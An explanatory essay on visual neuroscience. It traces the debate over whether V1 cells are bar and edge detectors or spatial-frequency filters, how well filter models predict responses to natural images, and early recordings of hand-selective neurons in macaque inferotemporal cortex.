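Researchers no longer accept the strict hierarchy. De Valois, Albrecht and Thorell (1982), in *Spatial Frequency Selectivity of Cells in Macaque Visual Cortex*, cite evidence that some complex cells receive signals directly from the geniculate nucleus. They also argue that simple cells must send signals to later areas, because a complex cell responds the same way to a white or a black line in the same place. If only complex cells sent signals out of V1, nobody could tell white from black.

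Even the proportions of simple and complex cells are uncertain. Among macaque cells classed as one or the other, 12 per cent were simple by Hubel and Wiesel's 1968 figures, while De Valois and colleagues found 61 per cent. The laboratories used different electrodes, sampled different parts of the visual field and sorted the cells by different methods, any of which might explain the gap.

### Who called them detectors

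Hubel and Wiesel did not use the word "detector" in their 1959 paper. Their 1962 paper's table of complex cells lists 50 as "activated by" a slit, 14 by an edge and 6 by a dark bar, wording that describes the test, not the cells' purpose. They also warned that finding a complex cell's best stimulus by trial and error could lead them to over- or underestimate how complicated the stimulus had to be.

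In his Nobel lecture, Hubel said that the cells are "best not thought of as 'line detectors'". A cell with an oriented field responds to a short stretch of contour, which could belong to a line or a curve. In Hubel's example of an egg seen on a dark background, cells whose fields lie inside the egg's outline are unaffected by the egg. Cells whose fields cross the outline respond if that part of it has roughly the right orientation. Seeing the egg's shape would therefore depend on a set of cells, and Hubel said that how later stages might combine their signals was a complete mystery.

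But they didn't entirely reject the idea of detectors. In 1962 they suggested that several complex cells might send signals to a single later cell, which would respond to a particular form almost wherever it appeared. A reader could reasonably see bar and edge cells as the first steps towards a cell for each recognisable shape.

Textbooks and popular accounts used the word "detector" more freely. Mollon's 1977 chapter includes simple, complex and hypercomplex cells in a growing catalogue of "feature detectors", and Scientific American's *Monday Pets* says that film of Hubel and Wiesel's experiments shows them mapping edge detectors. If an "edge detector" is a cell whose firing signals an edge, the term implies a claim that Hubel explicitly rejected for lines.

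### The cell as a filter

The rival description treats a simple cell as a filter, which adds up the light in its field after giving each point a weight:

r = f(w · s)

Here r is the cell's response in spikes per second. The stimulus, s, is a list of the brightnesses at each point of the receptive field relative to the background, where 1 is lighter, −1 is darker and 0 is the same. The list w gives the weight of each point, positive where light excites the cell and negative where it inhibits it. The dot means multiplying each brightness by its weight and adding up the results. The function f turns this sum into a firing rate. Since a cell can't fire fewer than zero spikes, the simplest f leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

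Hubel and Wiesel had already described most of this in words. They said that a simple cell adds light within regions and subtracts it between them, which is a weighted sum, and their map of the cell roughly shows the weights w. The filter description makes the map quantitative and drops the assumption that a particular shape is the cell's proper stimulus.

Suppose a field has only three points, with weights w = (−1, 2, −1). A pattern can produce a larger weighted sum just by being stronger, so a fair comparison gives every pattern the same energy, the sum of its squared brightness values. Dividing each weighted sum by the square root of the pattern's energy has the same effect.

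| Stimulus | s | Weighted sum | Energy | Sum at an energy of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin bar | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Edge | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Grating | (−1, 1, −1) | 4 | 3 | 2.31 |
| Filter's own shape | (−1, 2, −1) | 6 | 6 | 2.45 |

No other pattern of the same energy can beat the filter's own shape. To see why, treat w and s as arrows in a space with one dimension for each point of the field. Then

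w · s = |w| × |s| × cos θ

where |w| and |s| are the lengths of the arrows and θ is the angle between them. Fixing the stimulus energy fixes |s|, and the cell's weights fix |w|, so only the angle can change. The cosine is greatest, at 1, when the arrows point the same way, which means that the stimulus has the same proportions as the weights. Here the maximum is √6, or about 2.45.

Someone who tested this cell with light bars would find that a thin bar in the middle excites it, the same bar one point to either side silences it, and a bar covering all three points has no effect. They would call the cell a bar detector, and its weak response to an edge would seem to confirm this. Their measurements would all be correct, but the thin bar would appear to be the cell's preferred stimulus only because they never tried a grating.

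The best stimulus also depends on what the experimenter holds constant. If the limit is not on energy but on how far the screen can go above or below the background, say one unit, the filter's own shape must be scaled down to (−½, 1, −½). It then gives a sum of 3, while the grating gives 4. Under this limit, the best stimulus is as bright as possible wherever the filter's weight is positive and as dark as possible wherever it is negative.

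The same weighted sum also measures how sharply brightness curves at the middle point, because it equals twice the brightness there minus the brightness on either side. The arithmetic therefore gives no reason to prefer "bar", "grating" or "curvature" as the name for what the cell signals. *Qualitative shape from shading*, a 2025 paper, describes the fields of V1 cells as remarkably similar to filters used by engineers, and adds that one can also think of the cells as detectors of luminance curvature.

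One weighted sum can't describe a complex cell, but several can. Imagine a row of five points and three copies of the filter, centred on the second, third and fourth points. A thin bar at any of those three points gives 2 in one copy and zero or less in the others. If each copy turns negative sums into zero before the outputs are added, the total is 2 for all three positions, as in Hubel and Wiesel's scheme for complex cells. If the copies keep their negative sums, they act as a single filter with weights (−1, 1, 0, 1, −1), which gives no response to a bar in the middle. The complex cell's equal response at each position therefore depends on applying f before the addition.

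### Bars against gratings

If cells are filters, researchers can test which stimuli best match the pattern of their weights. In 1978 Russell De Valois, Duane Albrecht and Lisa Thorell published a chapter titled *Cortical cells: bar and edge detectors, or spatial frequency filters?* Spatial frequency is the number of cycles of a grating per degree of visual angle, where one cycle is a light stripe and a dark stripe.

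The three-point filter responds similarly to the bar, which reaches 82 per cent of the maximum sum, and the grating, which reaches 94 per cent. The gap widens if a cell has more side regions. With weights of (1, −2, 2, −2, 1), a thin bar reaches only 53 per cent of the maximum, while the grating (1, −1, 1, −1, 1) reaches 96 per cent. De Valois and colleagues reported that the cells most selective for spatial frequency have extra side regions, so a bar is an especially poor description of what those cells prefer.

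In 1980 the three researchers compared how cortical cells respond to bars and to gratings. In a later summary, De Valois and colleagues said that the cells are tuned much more narrowly to the frequency of a grating than to the width of a bar. Cortical cells are only somewhat more selective for bar width than cells in the geniculate nucleus, but the difference in selectivity for spatial frequency is as dramatic as it is for orientation.

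In their 1982 study, they measured this selectivity in 358 cells from macaque V1. They moved gratings of several frequencies and contrasts across each cell's field and found the contrast needed at each frequency to produce a fixed response. The less contrast a cell needed, the more sensitive it was to that frequency. They then measured each cell's bandwidth, the range of frequencies over which it kept at least half its peak sensitivity, in octaves, where one octave is a doubling of frequency. For example, a cell most sensitive at 7 cycles per degree and half as sensitive at 5 and 10 has a bandwidth of one octave.

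The median bandwidth was 1.4 octaves for simple cells and 1.5 for complex cells. A typical simple cell therefore stayed above half its peak sensitivity over only a 2.6-fold range of frequencies, though individual bandwidths ranged from 0.6 octaves to more than 2.5. Cells with fields near the centre of gaze had preferred frequencies ranging from 0.5 to 15 cycles per degree. Cells that were selective for frequency also tended to be selective for orientation, with a correlation of 0.5 across 168 cells. De Valois and colleagues concluded that cells were best seen as two-dimensional filters, each passing a limited range of frequencies and orientations.

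Experimenters also used gratings to test whether simple cells add up light as the formula requires. They held a grating still while its light and dark stripes repeatedly swapped brightness. At some positions of the grating, brightening in one half of each excitatory or inhibitory region should exactly balance dimming in the other half, so a cell that adds up light this way should not respond. A representative simple cell hardly responded at two such positions, while a complex cell responded at every position, firing twice in each cycle.

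When a grating drifted across the visual field, simple cells fired in time with the passing stripes, while complex cells mainly raised their average firing rate. Across 343 cells, the ratio of the response in time with the stripes to the rise in average rate fell into two clusters. De Valois and colleagues used gratings to argue against describing cells in terms of bars, but the responses to gratings supported Hubel and Wiesel's division into simple and complex cells.

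Peter Schiller, Barbara Finlay and Susan Volman had interpreted similar results differently in 1976. They found that cells in monkey cortex were narrowly tuned to sine-wave gratings, whose brightness changes smoothly, but broadly tuned to square-wave gratings, which have sharp borders. They concluded that the cells' main role was to detect bars and sharp stripes, and that a system built around smooth gratings would be useful only for blurred patterns. Their argument is appealing because animals rarely need to detect smooth gratings.

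De Valois and colleagues replied that a frequency filter would give exactly these results. A square-wave grating is the sum of a sine wave at its own frequency and weaker sine waves at odd multiples of that frequency (three times, five times and so on). A square-wave grating of 1 cycle per degree therefore also contains frequencies of 3 and 5, and should excite a cell tuned to between 2 and 5 cycles per degree. They compared a bar to a click, which excites cells throughout the inner ear because it contains so many sound frequencies, though nobody concludes from this that the ear analyses sound into clicks.

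The reply shows that we can't infer from a cell's broad tuning that it detects bars. It also answers the worry about blur, because sharp patterns contain sine waves too. But De Valois and colleagues also suggested that V1 might analyse images into spatial frequencies, and their evidence for this is weaker. A filter with several alternating regions will be narrowly tuned to gratings whatever later cells do with its output. The hidden units in Lehky and Sejnowski's network also had oriented fields, and they helped to calculate curvature from shading. Mollon listed other possible uses for cells tuned to spatial frequency, such as judging the density of a texture to separate an object from its background.

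A threshold can't separate shape from contrast, though a defender of detectors might say that it turns a filter into a detector because it makes the cell more selective at any one contrast. If the three-point cell fires only when its sum exceeds 2.2, then at an energy of 1 it responds to the grating but not to the bar or the edge. But doubling the bar's contrast raises the sum to 4, and quadrupling the edge's contrast raises it to about 2.8, so both now make the cell fire. To separate shape from contrast, the brain would need to compare several cells or adjust each cell's response to the overall contrast.

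### Gabor functions

In *Spatial Summation in the Receptive Fields of Simple Cells*, Movshon, Thompson and Tolhurst (1978) measured how strongly simple cells in cats responded to thin stationary lines at different places in the receptive field. They then calculated the same responses from the cells' tuning to gratings. The measured and calculated responses agreed well. This weakens the case for choosing either lines or gratings as the cell's true stimulus, because a cell's tuning to gratings predicts its responses to lines.

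Bars and gratings also have complementary faults as descriptions. A thin bar has a definite position but contains a wide range of spatial frequencies, while an endless grating has one frequency but no position. A simple cell is selective for both, within limits. A Gabor function, named after the physicist Dennis Gabor, describes this compromise as a grating that fades out in every direction:

w(x, y) = exp(−x²/2a² − y²/2b²) × cos(2πkx + φ)

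Here x is the distance across the stripes from the centre of the field, and y is the distance along them. The first factor is a smooth hump, and a and b set its width and length. The second is a grating of spatial frequency k. The phase, φ, sets where the stripes fall under the hump. When φ is 0, an excitatory strip lies in the centre with an inhibitory one on each side, as in a typical bar cell. When φ is 90 degrees, an excitatory region lies next to an equal inhibitory one, as in an edge cell.

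Judson Jones and Larry Palmer tested this description on simple cells in the cat in *An Evaluation of the Two-Dimensional Gabor Filter Model of Simple Receptive Fields in Cat Striate Cortex* (1987). They mapped each cell's receptive field with small light and dark spots and, separately, measured its responses to gratings of many frequencies and orientations. They then fitted a Gabor function to each map. The remaining errors had no spatial pattern and were statistically indistinguishable from noise. Most of the values estimated from the spots also agreed closely with those estimated from the gratings, as they should if the cells add up light in the way the description requires.

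Jones and Palmer also found that the phases were spread evenly, with many cells falling between the values that give a bar and those that give an edge. If bar cells and edge cells were separate types, the phases should have clustered around those values. Hubel and Wiesel had found signs of this continuum in 1962. Of the 116 simple cells whose fields they could sort by layout, 40 had a narrow centre with matching flanks and 17 had just two regions side by side. Another 38 had a narrow centre with unequal flanks, placing them between bar cells and edge cells. "Bar" and "edge" therefore seem to be convenient names for positions on a continuum, all of which a Gabor function can describe.

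A Gabor function only describes the weights w, and simple cells respond in ways that no fixed set of weights can explain. For instance, adding a second grating at right angles to the preferred one often reduces a simple cell's response, even when the second grating has no effect by itself. A grating that contributes zero to the weighted sum can't reduce it. Later models therefore keep the filter but add interactions between cells.

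### What both sides showed their cells

Both sides relied on artificial stimuli. Hubel and Wiesel used slits, edges and dark bars. They also tried curved objects and more complicated patterns on some complex cells, but these were still shapes on a plain screen. De Valois and colleagues produced their gratings and bars on an oscilloscope, and Jones and Palmer combined gratings with spots. Comparing bars with gratings can show which better describes a cell's weights, but not how well those weights predict the cell's response to a hedge or a face.

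Both descriptions make predictions about such scenes. Hubel claimed that if we know which stimuli a cell responds to and which it ignores, we can predict its response to any visual scene, such as the egg. The filter model is also meant to predict the response to any scene, but as a number, since anyone who has measured w and f can use a photograph as s and calculate r. Its predictions may not always be accurate. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, a 2026 study, 83 per cent of simulated simple cells preferred a single grating, while 99 per cent of mouse V1 neurons, as modelled from recordings, preferred an image containing an object's boundary.

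## What natural images showed about bar and edge cells

Filter models are in principle easy to check against photographs, but David and Gallant (2005) remarked in *Predicting neuronal responses during natural vision* that hardly anyone had tested them on natural stimuli. When several laboratories began to do so, the models did much worse than their success with gratings had suggested. Physiologists still disagree about why.

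### Fitting a model to one stimulus and predicting another

The most informative test compares two versions of the same model of the same neuron:

1. Show the neuron artificial stimuli, such as gratings, and adjust the model's weights until it matches the responses.
2. Show the neuron natural film, and fit a second copy of the model to those responses.
3. Keep back a stretch of natural film that neither copy has been fitted to.
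4. Use both copies to predict the neuron's response to that stretch, and compare the predictions with the recording.

If the model describes the neuron correctly, both copies should end up with nearly the same weights and predict about equally well. If the copy fitted to gratings does clearly worse, the gratings failed to reveal something that matters in natural scenes. Some of the film must be kept out of the fitting because a model with hundreds of adjustable weights will partly fit the noise in its data, and scoring it on the same data would make it look better than it is.

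Noise also keeps even a perfect model from scoring 100 per cent, because the same film never produces exactly the same spikes twice. David and Gallant therefore estimated what they called the explainable variance, the share of the variation in a neuron's response that a perfect model could predict. If half of the variation is noise, a model that predicts 20 per cent of the total has predicted 40 per cent of the explainable part.

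### Gratings against simulated viewing

Stephen David, William Vinje and Jack Gallant ran this test on V1 neurons in awake macaques and published it in 2004 as *Natural Stimulus Statistics Alter the Receptive Field Structure of V1 Neurons*. A monkey looking around a scene moves its eyes several times a second, which makes it hard to know exactly what falls on a receptive field. The experimenters therefore had the monkey hold its gaze still while they showed it films made from patches of a photograph. The patches followed a path that imitated a monkey's eye movements, resting briefly on one place and then jumping to the next. For the artificial stimulus, they showed a rapid sequence of random gratings.

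Gallant describes the model in Carandini, Demb and colleagues (2005), *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?*, a joint review by eight vision scientists. The model takes a weighted sum of the strengths of each orientation, spatial frequency and phase in the image, then applies a threshold. It can represent both simple and complex cells, so the test did not require treating every neuron as a single filter.

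On average, the model fitted to natural film predicted responses to new natural film more than twice as accurately as the model fitted to gratings, and it did better in over three-quarters of the neurons. The model fitted to gratings, however, was better at predicting new responses to gratings. Both models were incomplete descriptions of the neuron that worked best for stimuli similar to those used to fit them.

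A third stimulus, natural images in rapid, random order, helped separate the effect of natural pictures from that of natural timing. Timing had the larger effect. As it became more natural, the fitted responses showed more short-term adaptation, and suppression more often followed excitation. A model that adds up recent input with fixed weights cannot represent this properly.

The pictures themselves had a subtler effect. The orientations and spatial frequencies that excited a neuron stayed much the same, but those that inhibited it changed in complicated ways. Names such as "vertical edge cell" describe only what excites a cell, so they don't capture most of this change.

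Even the fit to natural film predicted only about 20 per cent of the total variance in new responses to natural stimuli. In their later study of 72 neurons, David and Gallant allowed for noise and compared two models fitted to natural film. A linear filter followed by a threshold predicted 21 per cent of the explainable variance on average. A model that used the strength of each orientation and spatial frequency but ignored phase predicted 40 per cent.

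The more successful model ignored phase, which distinguishes a bar-shaped field from an edge-shaped one in a Gabor function. This is a problem for the names "bar cell" and "edge cell". But the result doesn't show that phase never matters, because the average includes complex cells, for which a linear filter was bound to fail.

### Photographs that left the trigger feature alone

Still photographs gave a more favourable result. In the joint review, David Tolhurst describes an experiment by Smyth and colleagues, who flashed 500 photographs at anaesthetised ferrets for a tenth of a second each while recording from simple cells. For one cell, Tolhurst fitted a Gabor function to a map made with small squares and used it to predict the response to every photograph. The correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.73, so the filter accounted for about 53 per cent of the variance.

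The photograph that excited this cell most contained a border between light and dark, at the angle the map predicted. The light and dark sides were reversed, so the cell fired when the photograph disappeared, as the map also predicted. Tolhurst concluded that natural images showed little sign of altering the basic "trigger features" of simple cells.

He acknowledged that this cell was the best predicted of those in the study, so 53 per cent is closer to an upper limit than to a typical score. The photographs were also still, so they lacked the natural timing that mattered most in the macaque experiment. The two results are compatible if a simple cell's preferred pattern is fairly stable but the size and timing of its responses depend on what came before.

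### What surrounds the receptive field

A natural scene also extends well beyond the patch that a physiologist usually tests. The classical receptive field is the region where a stimulus alone can make a neuron fire. A stimulus in the surrounding region doesn't make the neuron fire by itself, but it can strengthen or weaken the response to something inside the field. Vinje and Gallant (2000), in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, measured how much this surrounding region affects responses.

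They recorded from 61 V1 neurons in two awake macaques, using films of the same simulated eye movements. The patch of scene was as wide as the classical receptive field, or two, three or four times as wide. For each size they calculated how sparse the response was, meaning how far the neuron concentrated its spikes in a few frames of the film:

S = (1 − A) ÷ (1 − 1/n), where A = (mean of r)² ÷ (mean of r²)

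Here r is the response to each frame and n is the number of frames. Suppose a film has four frames and a neuron fires 20 spikes in all. If it fires five spikes to each frame, S is 0 per cent. If it fires ten to each of two frames, S is 67 per cent. If it fires all 20 to one frame, S is 100 per cent.

Average sparseness rose from 41 per cent with the smallest patch to 52 per cent with a patch twice as wide, 61 per cent at three times the width and 62 per cent at four times. In a subset of 36 neurons, the widest patch significantly changed the response to 29 per cent of the frames, and it suppressed responses about four and a half times as often as it increased them. The response to the same contour inside the receptive field could therefore be strong or weak, depending on what surrounded it.

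Neurons' responses also became less alike as the patch grew. Vinje and Gallant compared pairs of neurons that had seen nearly the same film, treating each neuron's responses as a vector with one dimension per frame. A small angle between two vectors means the neurons responded to much the same frames. The average angle was 51° for the small patch and 67° for the largest. Two cells that a physiologist would give the same name after testing with a small patch may therefore respond quite differently to a whole scene.

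S measures only how few frames make a neuron fire, so a higher S with the wider scene doesn't show that these neurons have become better detectors. A neuron could score 100 per cent by responding to a single frame unrelated to the stimulus it is named after.

These results also don't depend on using natural images. Vinje and Gallant measured sparseness in 22 neurons with sequences of gratings, one and two times as wide as the receptive field, and found no significant difference from natural film. Hubel and Wiesel had used only lines when they discovered end-stopped cells, which show a special case of suppression from beyond the preferred line. An experimenter who uses only small patches will miss the effect of the surroundings, whether the patches show natural images or gratings.

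### Olshausen and Field's missing 85 per cent

In 2005 Bruno Olshausen and David Field argued that as much as 85 per cent of what V1 does remained unexplained. They estimated that physiologists had adequately sampled perhaps 40 per cent of V1's neurons, and that the best models predicted 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in those neurons' responses to natural scenes. Multiplying the two estimates gives 12 to 16 per cent explained.

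Olshausen (2004), in *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, explains the 40 per cent figure. Microelectrodes miss perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of neurons because their spikes are too small, another 5 to 10 per cent because they don't respond visibly to the stimuli, and 50 to 60 per cent because they rarely fire. These groups overlap somewhat, and Olshausen considered 40 per cent a generous estimate of the neurons that remained.

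The figure for rarely firing neurons depends on an argument about energy. Spikes use a lot of it, and estimates of the brain's energy supply suggest that neurons in the primate cortex can't average much more than about one spike a second. Many published recordings show higher rates even when nothing is happening on the screen, so Hubel and Wiesel were probably right to suspect that they had missed many quiet cells.

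Olshausen illustrates the bias by assuming that firing rates follow an exponential distribution, in which low rates are common and high ones increasingly rare. The share of neurons that fire faster than a threshold T is then e^(−T/m), where m is the true average rate. If m is one spike a second and the experimenter notices only neurons that fire faster than one spike a second, they will find 37 per cent of the population, and these neurons will average two spikes a second. If m is four and the threshold is unchanged, they will find 78 per cent. The estimate of how many neurons are missing therefore depends heavily on the assumed average.

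A later survey of visual neurons in mice supports the worry about sampling. Technology Networks' *Nine Out of Ten Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way We Thought* reports that researchers at the Allen Institute analysed some 60,000 neurons with a method that also detects cells with subtle responses. Fewer than 10 per cent behaved as the textbook model predicts. About two-thirds of the rest responded reliably but more selectively than it predicts, and the others did not respond reliably to anything in the experiment. These proportions may not hold in cats or monkeys, which have much sharper vision than mice, but they suggest that the cells described in textbooks were partly the ones that were easiest to find.

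Olshausen and Field also criticised the stimuli and the theories. Nobody can test every possible stimulus, so experimenters have to choose stimuli based on assumptions about the neuron. Olshausen and Field thought the relevant behaviour was most likely to appear with scenes that animals actually see.

Olshausen and Field also doubted that V1 cells signal edges at all. Despite much effort in computer vision, nobody had found even the simple outline of an object with filters like those in models of simple or complex cells. Shadows and textures also set off such filters, and parts of a real outline may have almost no contrast. They thought it more useful to ask how V1 helps the brain work out the three-dimensional surfaces in a scene.

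The 85 per cent figure is best treated as a provocative summary. It counts every neglected neuron as completely unexplained, although some may turn out to be ordinary simple cells that fire less. The variance a model explains also depends on whether one counts spikes in bins of 10 or 100 milliseconds, and the joint review lists the lack of an agreed timescale among the obstacles to comparing models. But either of the estimates behind the figure would be embarrassing on its own for a field that had studied V1 for over forty years.

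### Rust and Movshon's defence of artificial stimuli

Nicole Rust and Anthony Movshon (2005) thought that this gloomy assessment, and the accompanying enthusiasm for natural images, rested on a mistake. In *In praise of artifice*, they agreed that a good model must eventually predict responses to natural scenes, but they objected to using such scenes to build the model.

They began with what experimenters had learned from artificial stimuli. By 2005 physiologists had added five things to the old filter models: extra filters, adjustments to sensitivity that depend on the light, contrast and timing of the current stimulus, slower adaptation to contrast, suppression from outside the receptive field, and more realistic rules for producing spikes. All five came from experiments with bars, gratings and other synthetic stimuli, and none from experiments with natural images. This is a fair point,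 although for most of that time hardly anyone had been looking with natural images.

Rust and Movshon then argued that the natural-scene experiments had tested the wrong model. The models tested were mostly versions of the old one and left out most of the five additions, so their poor scores were no surprise. The low percentages might reflect known mechanisms that nobody had put into the equations. They added that nobody had found a response to natural stimuli that the full new model couldn't explain.

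That last claim is weaker than it sounds, because they conceded that there was no method for fitting the full model to an individual cell, so nobody could have found such a response. In the joint review, Olshausen also gives a reason to doubt that the known additions would be enough. In the lateral geniculate nucleus, a linear model predicts nearly every burst of firing and mostly gets only the size wrong, which adjusting the sensitivity can correct. In V1, the models miss some bursts and predict others that don't happen. Adjusting the sensitivity can't correct a missed burst, because it only multiplies the predicted response, which is zero. But the extra filters on Rust and Movshon's list might predict the missed bursts, so these errors don't show whether the known additions would be enough.

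Their main technical objection is that the parts of a natural image are correlated. Neighbouring points tend to have similar brightness, and contours continue from one place to the next. If a cell responds only to the middle of a contour, the ends will usually be present when it fires, so a simple analysis may make it seem that the cell responds to them too. Random noise avoids this problem because each point varies independently. Analysts can correct for the correlations, but only by assuming something about how the cell works, which is what they were trying to discover.

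Finally, Rust and Movshon argued that if the complete model still failed on natural scenes, the failure would show that something was missing but not what. To find out, a physiologist would have to design artificial stimuli that separate one possible mechanism from another. This seems right for anyone who wants to know the mechanism. In the experiments on natural viewing, for example, David and his colleagues could separate the effects of pictures from those of timing only by showing natural photographs in random order, which is an unnatural stimulus.

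Rust and Movshon accepted that natural images could be useful in early exploration, particularly in later visual areas where nobody knows what the neurons respond to, but they thought V1 was past that stage. Movshon has since made the same case at a meeting described in the Vision Sciences Society's *Artifice versus realism as an experimental methodology*. The meeting's organisers noted that the vast majority of experiments still used very artificial stimuli and tasks.

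### A wider range or a changed cell

A model fitted to artificial stimuli can fail on natural ones for two reasons. First, the neuron may follow a fixed rule that the artificial stimuli tested only in part. Suppose a cell's spike count is the square of its filter's output, and noise produces outputs of up to 1 while natural scenes produce outputs of up to 3.5. A model fitted only to the noise might be a straight line, with one spike per unit of output. It would predict 3.5 spikes at the top of the natural range, but the cell would fire about 12. Testing a wider range of stimuli would fix this. Second, the neuron may adapt, so that after some time with natural scenes it follows a different rule and responds differently even to the same stimulus. The model must then also include the neuron's recent history.

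For *How Stimulus Statistics Affect The Receptive Fields of V1 Cells* (2021), Almasi, Sun and colleagues showed anaesthetised cats alternating blocks of random noise and natural scenes with the same overall contrast. They found about twice as many filters per cell with natural scenes as with noise. In a typical case, they found one filter with noise and three with natural scenes. In 90 per cent of cells, the filters found with noise could be treated as part of the set found with natural scenes, so the description based on noise was incomplete but not really wrong.

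Almasi and colleagues traced the difference to the contrast of the patterns that drive the cells. Edges and contours in natural scenes sometimes match a filter closely, but random noise hardly ever does. One filter's pattern reached only 10 per cent of its possible contrast in the noise, compared with 35 per cent in the natural scenes. The team also interpreted the extra filters as a form of adaptation, but a fixed cell with filters that need a strong stimulus would produce much the same result.

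Sharpee, Sugihara and colleagues (2006) make a better case for adaptation in *Adaptive Filtering Enhances Information Transmission in Visual Cortex*. They studied 40 simple cells in anaesthetised cats and found that the cells' filters changed over periods from 40 seconds to many minutes. Natural scenes contain a lot of slow, coarse variation in brightness, and the cells became less sensitive to it while the cats were shown these scenes. As a result, each cell's spikes carried more information about the current stimuli than they would have with a filter adapted to different stimuli.

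Sharpee and colleagues also showed that Rust and Movshon had been right to worry about correlations. In all 40 cells, the usual correction for them made the natural and noise filters look more different than they were. Earlier studies, including the one by David and colleagues, had used corrections of this kind, so some of the changes they reported in the fitted fields may be artefacts. The advantage in predicting responses to new film is more reliable, because a filter's bias doesn't improve its predictions on recordings that weren't used to fit it.

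### What larger recordings found

In *Complex Pattern Selectivity in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex Revealed by Large-Scale Two-Photon Imaging* (2018), Shiming Tang, Tai Sing Lee and colleagues tested many more shapes than earlier physiologists could. They used a microscope to watch large numbers of V1 neurons at once in awake monkeys, with a protein that glows when a neuron is active. A large share of the neurons near the surface of V1 responded more strongly to corners, curves or crosses than to the lines and edges that make them up. Anyone testing these neurons with bars would have found an orientation that worked reasonably well and called them bar or edge cells.

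Tang and colleagues showed this with drawn patterns rather than natural scenes, but they had time to test a very long list of stimuli, which Hubel and Wiesel did not. The result is therefore a stronger argument against small stimulus sets than against artificial ones, and it partly supports Rust and Movshon. It also lends some support to the old suspicion that certain hypercomplex cells measure curvature.

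For *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019), Edgar Walker, Fabian Sinz and colleagues recorded from thousands of neurons in the V1 of mice looking at natural images, and trained an artificial network to predict the responses. Without drawing up a list of candidates, they then used the network to search for the image that would excite each neuron most, as Höfling and colleagues later did for the retina. Many of the resulting images had complex features, such as sharp corners and patches of texture, and looked very different from Gabor patches. When the experimenters showed the mice these images, the same neurons responded more strongly than they did to the control images.

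This is good evidence that many mouse neurons have a preferred stimulus other than a Gabor patch. It is less useful for naming them, because this search, like the one on the retina, finds only the stimulus that produces each neuron's strongest response.

David and his co-authors tested whether a model fitted to gratings could predict responses to natural scenes. Eric Wang, Paul Fahey and colleagues tested the reverse in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025). They trained a large network on the responses of mouse visual cortex to natural film, and it predicted responses to artificial stimuli it had not been trained on, including moving dots and noise patterns. In the macaque study, a model fitted to natural film had lost accuracy when predicting responses to other kinds of stimulus. A large enough network trained on enough film seems to capture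 much more of a neuron's behaviour.

A network trained on natural stimuli can predict a cell's responses very well, which weakens Rust and Movshon's claim that such stimuli are too complex to build a model from. Experimenters can then easily test the network with millions of gratings, bars or corners. But the network has a huge number of weights and doesn't explain why the cell fires. To find out why, experimenters still have to probe the network with simple stimuli, much as they would probe the cell.

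### Orientation and edges under the four tests

Of the properties that physiologists measured with bars and gratings, preferred orientation holds up best under natural images. In the joint review, Yang Dan describes how she and her colleagues estimated the filters of cat complex cells from natural images, then used them to predict each cell's responses to gratings. The predicted best orientation differed from the measured one by only 3.6° on average, and the width of the tuning curve by 6.3°. Sharpee and colleagues likewise found no systematic shift in preferred orientation between noise, natural scenes and gratings, although other properties of the filters changed. So if gratings show that a cell prefers near-vertical contours, we can expect it to prefer them in natural scenes too.

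A label can correctly name what a cell prefers but be of little help in predicting how many spikes it will fire in the next second of film. The filters that gave Dan accurate orientations predicted the cells' responses to natural images well below the limit set by noise. Felsen and colleagues (2005) found one reason in cats. Natural images drove the cells more strongly than random patterns did, even though the filters were similar.

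"Edge detector" is harder to defend, particularly on specificity. *Contextual modulation of sensitivity to naturalistic image structure in macaque V2* compares computer-made textures that look natural with noise that has the same orientations and spatial frequencies. The noise has scrambled phases, which breaks up the contours and other arrangements that make the textures look natural. On average, V1 neurons fire equally to both, while neurons in V2, the next visual area, fire more to the textures. If V1 neurons mainly signalled edges, scrambling the edges should reduce their firing. The average could hide some neurons that prefer the texture and others that prefer the noise, and a texture isn't the outline of an object, but the result is much what one would expect if V1 neurons were filters.

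The name also does poorly on sensitivity. Vinje and Gallant used films to show that the surroundings can suppress a neuron's response to whatever lies in its receptive field. A neuron that responds well to an edge on a blank screen may therefore respond weakly to the same edge among twigs.

A revised version of the name has its best chance in the mouse, where nearly all the neurons modelled in the 2026 study of bipartite invariance preferred an image containing an object's boundary. Beyond this preference, researchers would still need to show that the neurons respond little to scenes with shadows or texture but no boundary, a test that simpler filters fail.

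None of these experiments tested whether animals use the supposed edge cells to find the outlines of objects. The experimenters recorded from neurons or built models of them, but did not silence the cells and check whether the animal could still find outlines. Such a test would be much harder in V1 than in a fly, because cells that prefer the same orientation also carry information about texture, shading and movement. An animal that lost them would probably have difficulty with far more than edges.

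## Hand cells and face cells

In the inferotemporal cortex, several stages beyond V1, physiologists again name neurons after whole things that matter to the animal, calling them hand cells and face cells. They have tested these names more thoroughly than "bug detector" or "edge cell", using jumbled pictures, computer-generated faces, films and drugs that silence part of the brain.

### The shadow of a hand

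Monkeys that lose their inferotemporal cortex still see fine detail but have great trouble learning to tell patterns apart. In the 1960s Charles Gross, Carlos Eduardo Rocha-Miranda and David Bender, then at Harvard, wanted to know what neurons in this region respond to. They lightly anaesthetised and paralysed macaques, faced them towards a screen, and moved slits of light across it, as Hubel and Wiesel had done, or the shadows of cardboard shapes. Their full account, *Visual Properties of Neurons in Inferotemporal Cortex of the Macaque* (1972), covers 263 neurons. The neurons' receptive fields were much larger than those in V1, typically about 20° across, and always included the centre of gaze.

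One neuron had not responded to any light stimulus, but it fired vigorously when an experimenter happened to wave a hand at the screen. The team spent the next 12 hours cutting shapes out of paper to find its trigger feature. They ranked the shapes by the response each produced and looked for a physical property, such as size, that would give the same order, but found none. The order matched how much each shape looked to them like the shadow of a monkey's hand. The paper shows nine of the shapes in six grades, from no response to the strongest. The neuron responded well to fingers pointing up or sideways and hardly at all to fingers pointing down. The team remarked that a monkey usually sees its own fingers pointing up or sideways.

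With the words "for us", Gross and colleagues acknowledged a weakness, since the people who judged which shapes looked like hands had already heard the neuron's responses. The discovery also depended on luck, because without the wave of a hand they would have listed the neuron as unresponsive. They called their stimuli "impoverished" and suspected that many of their apparently unselective neurons had trigger features that nobody had tried. At least three neurons responded better to coloured pictures, such as photographs of faces or trees, than to slits, but the team never worked out what in the pictures mattered.

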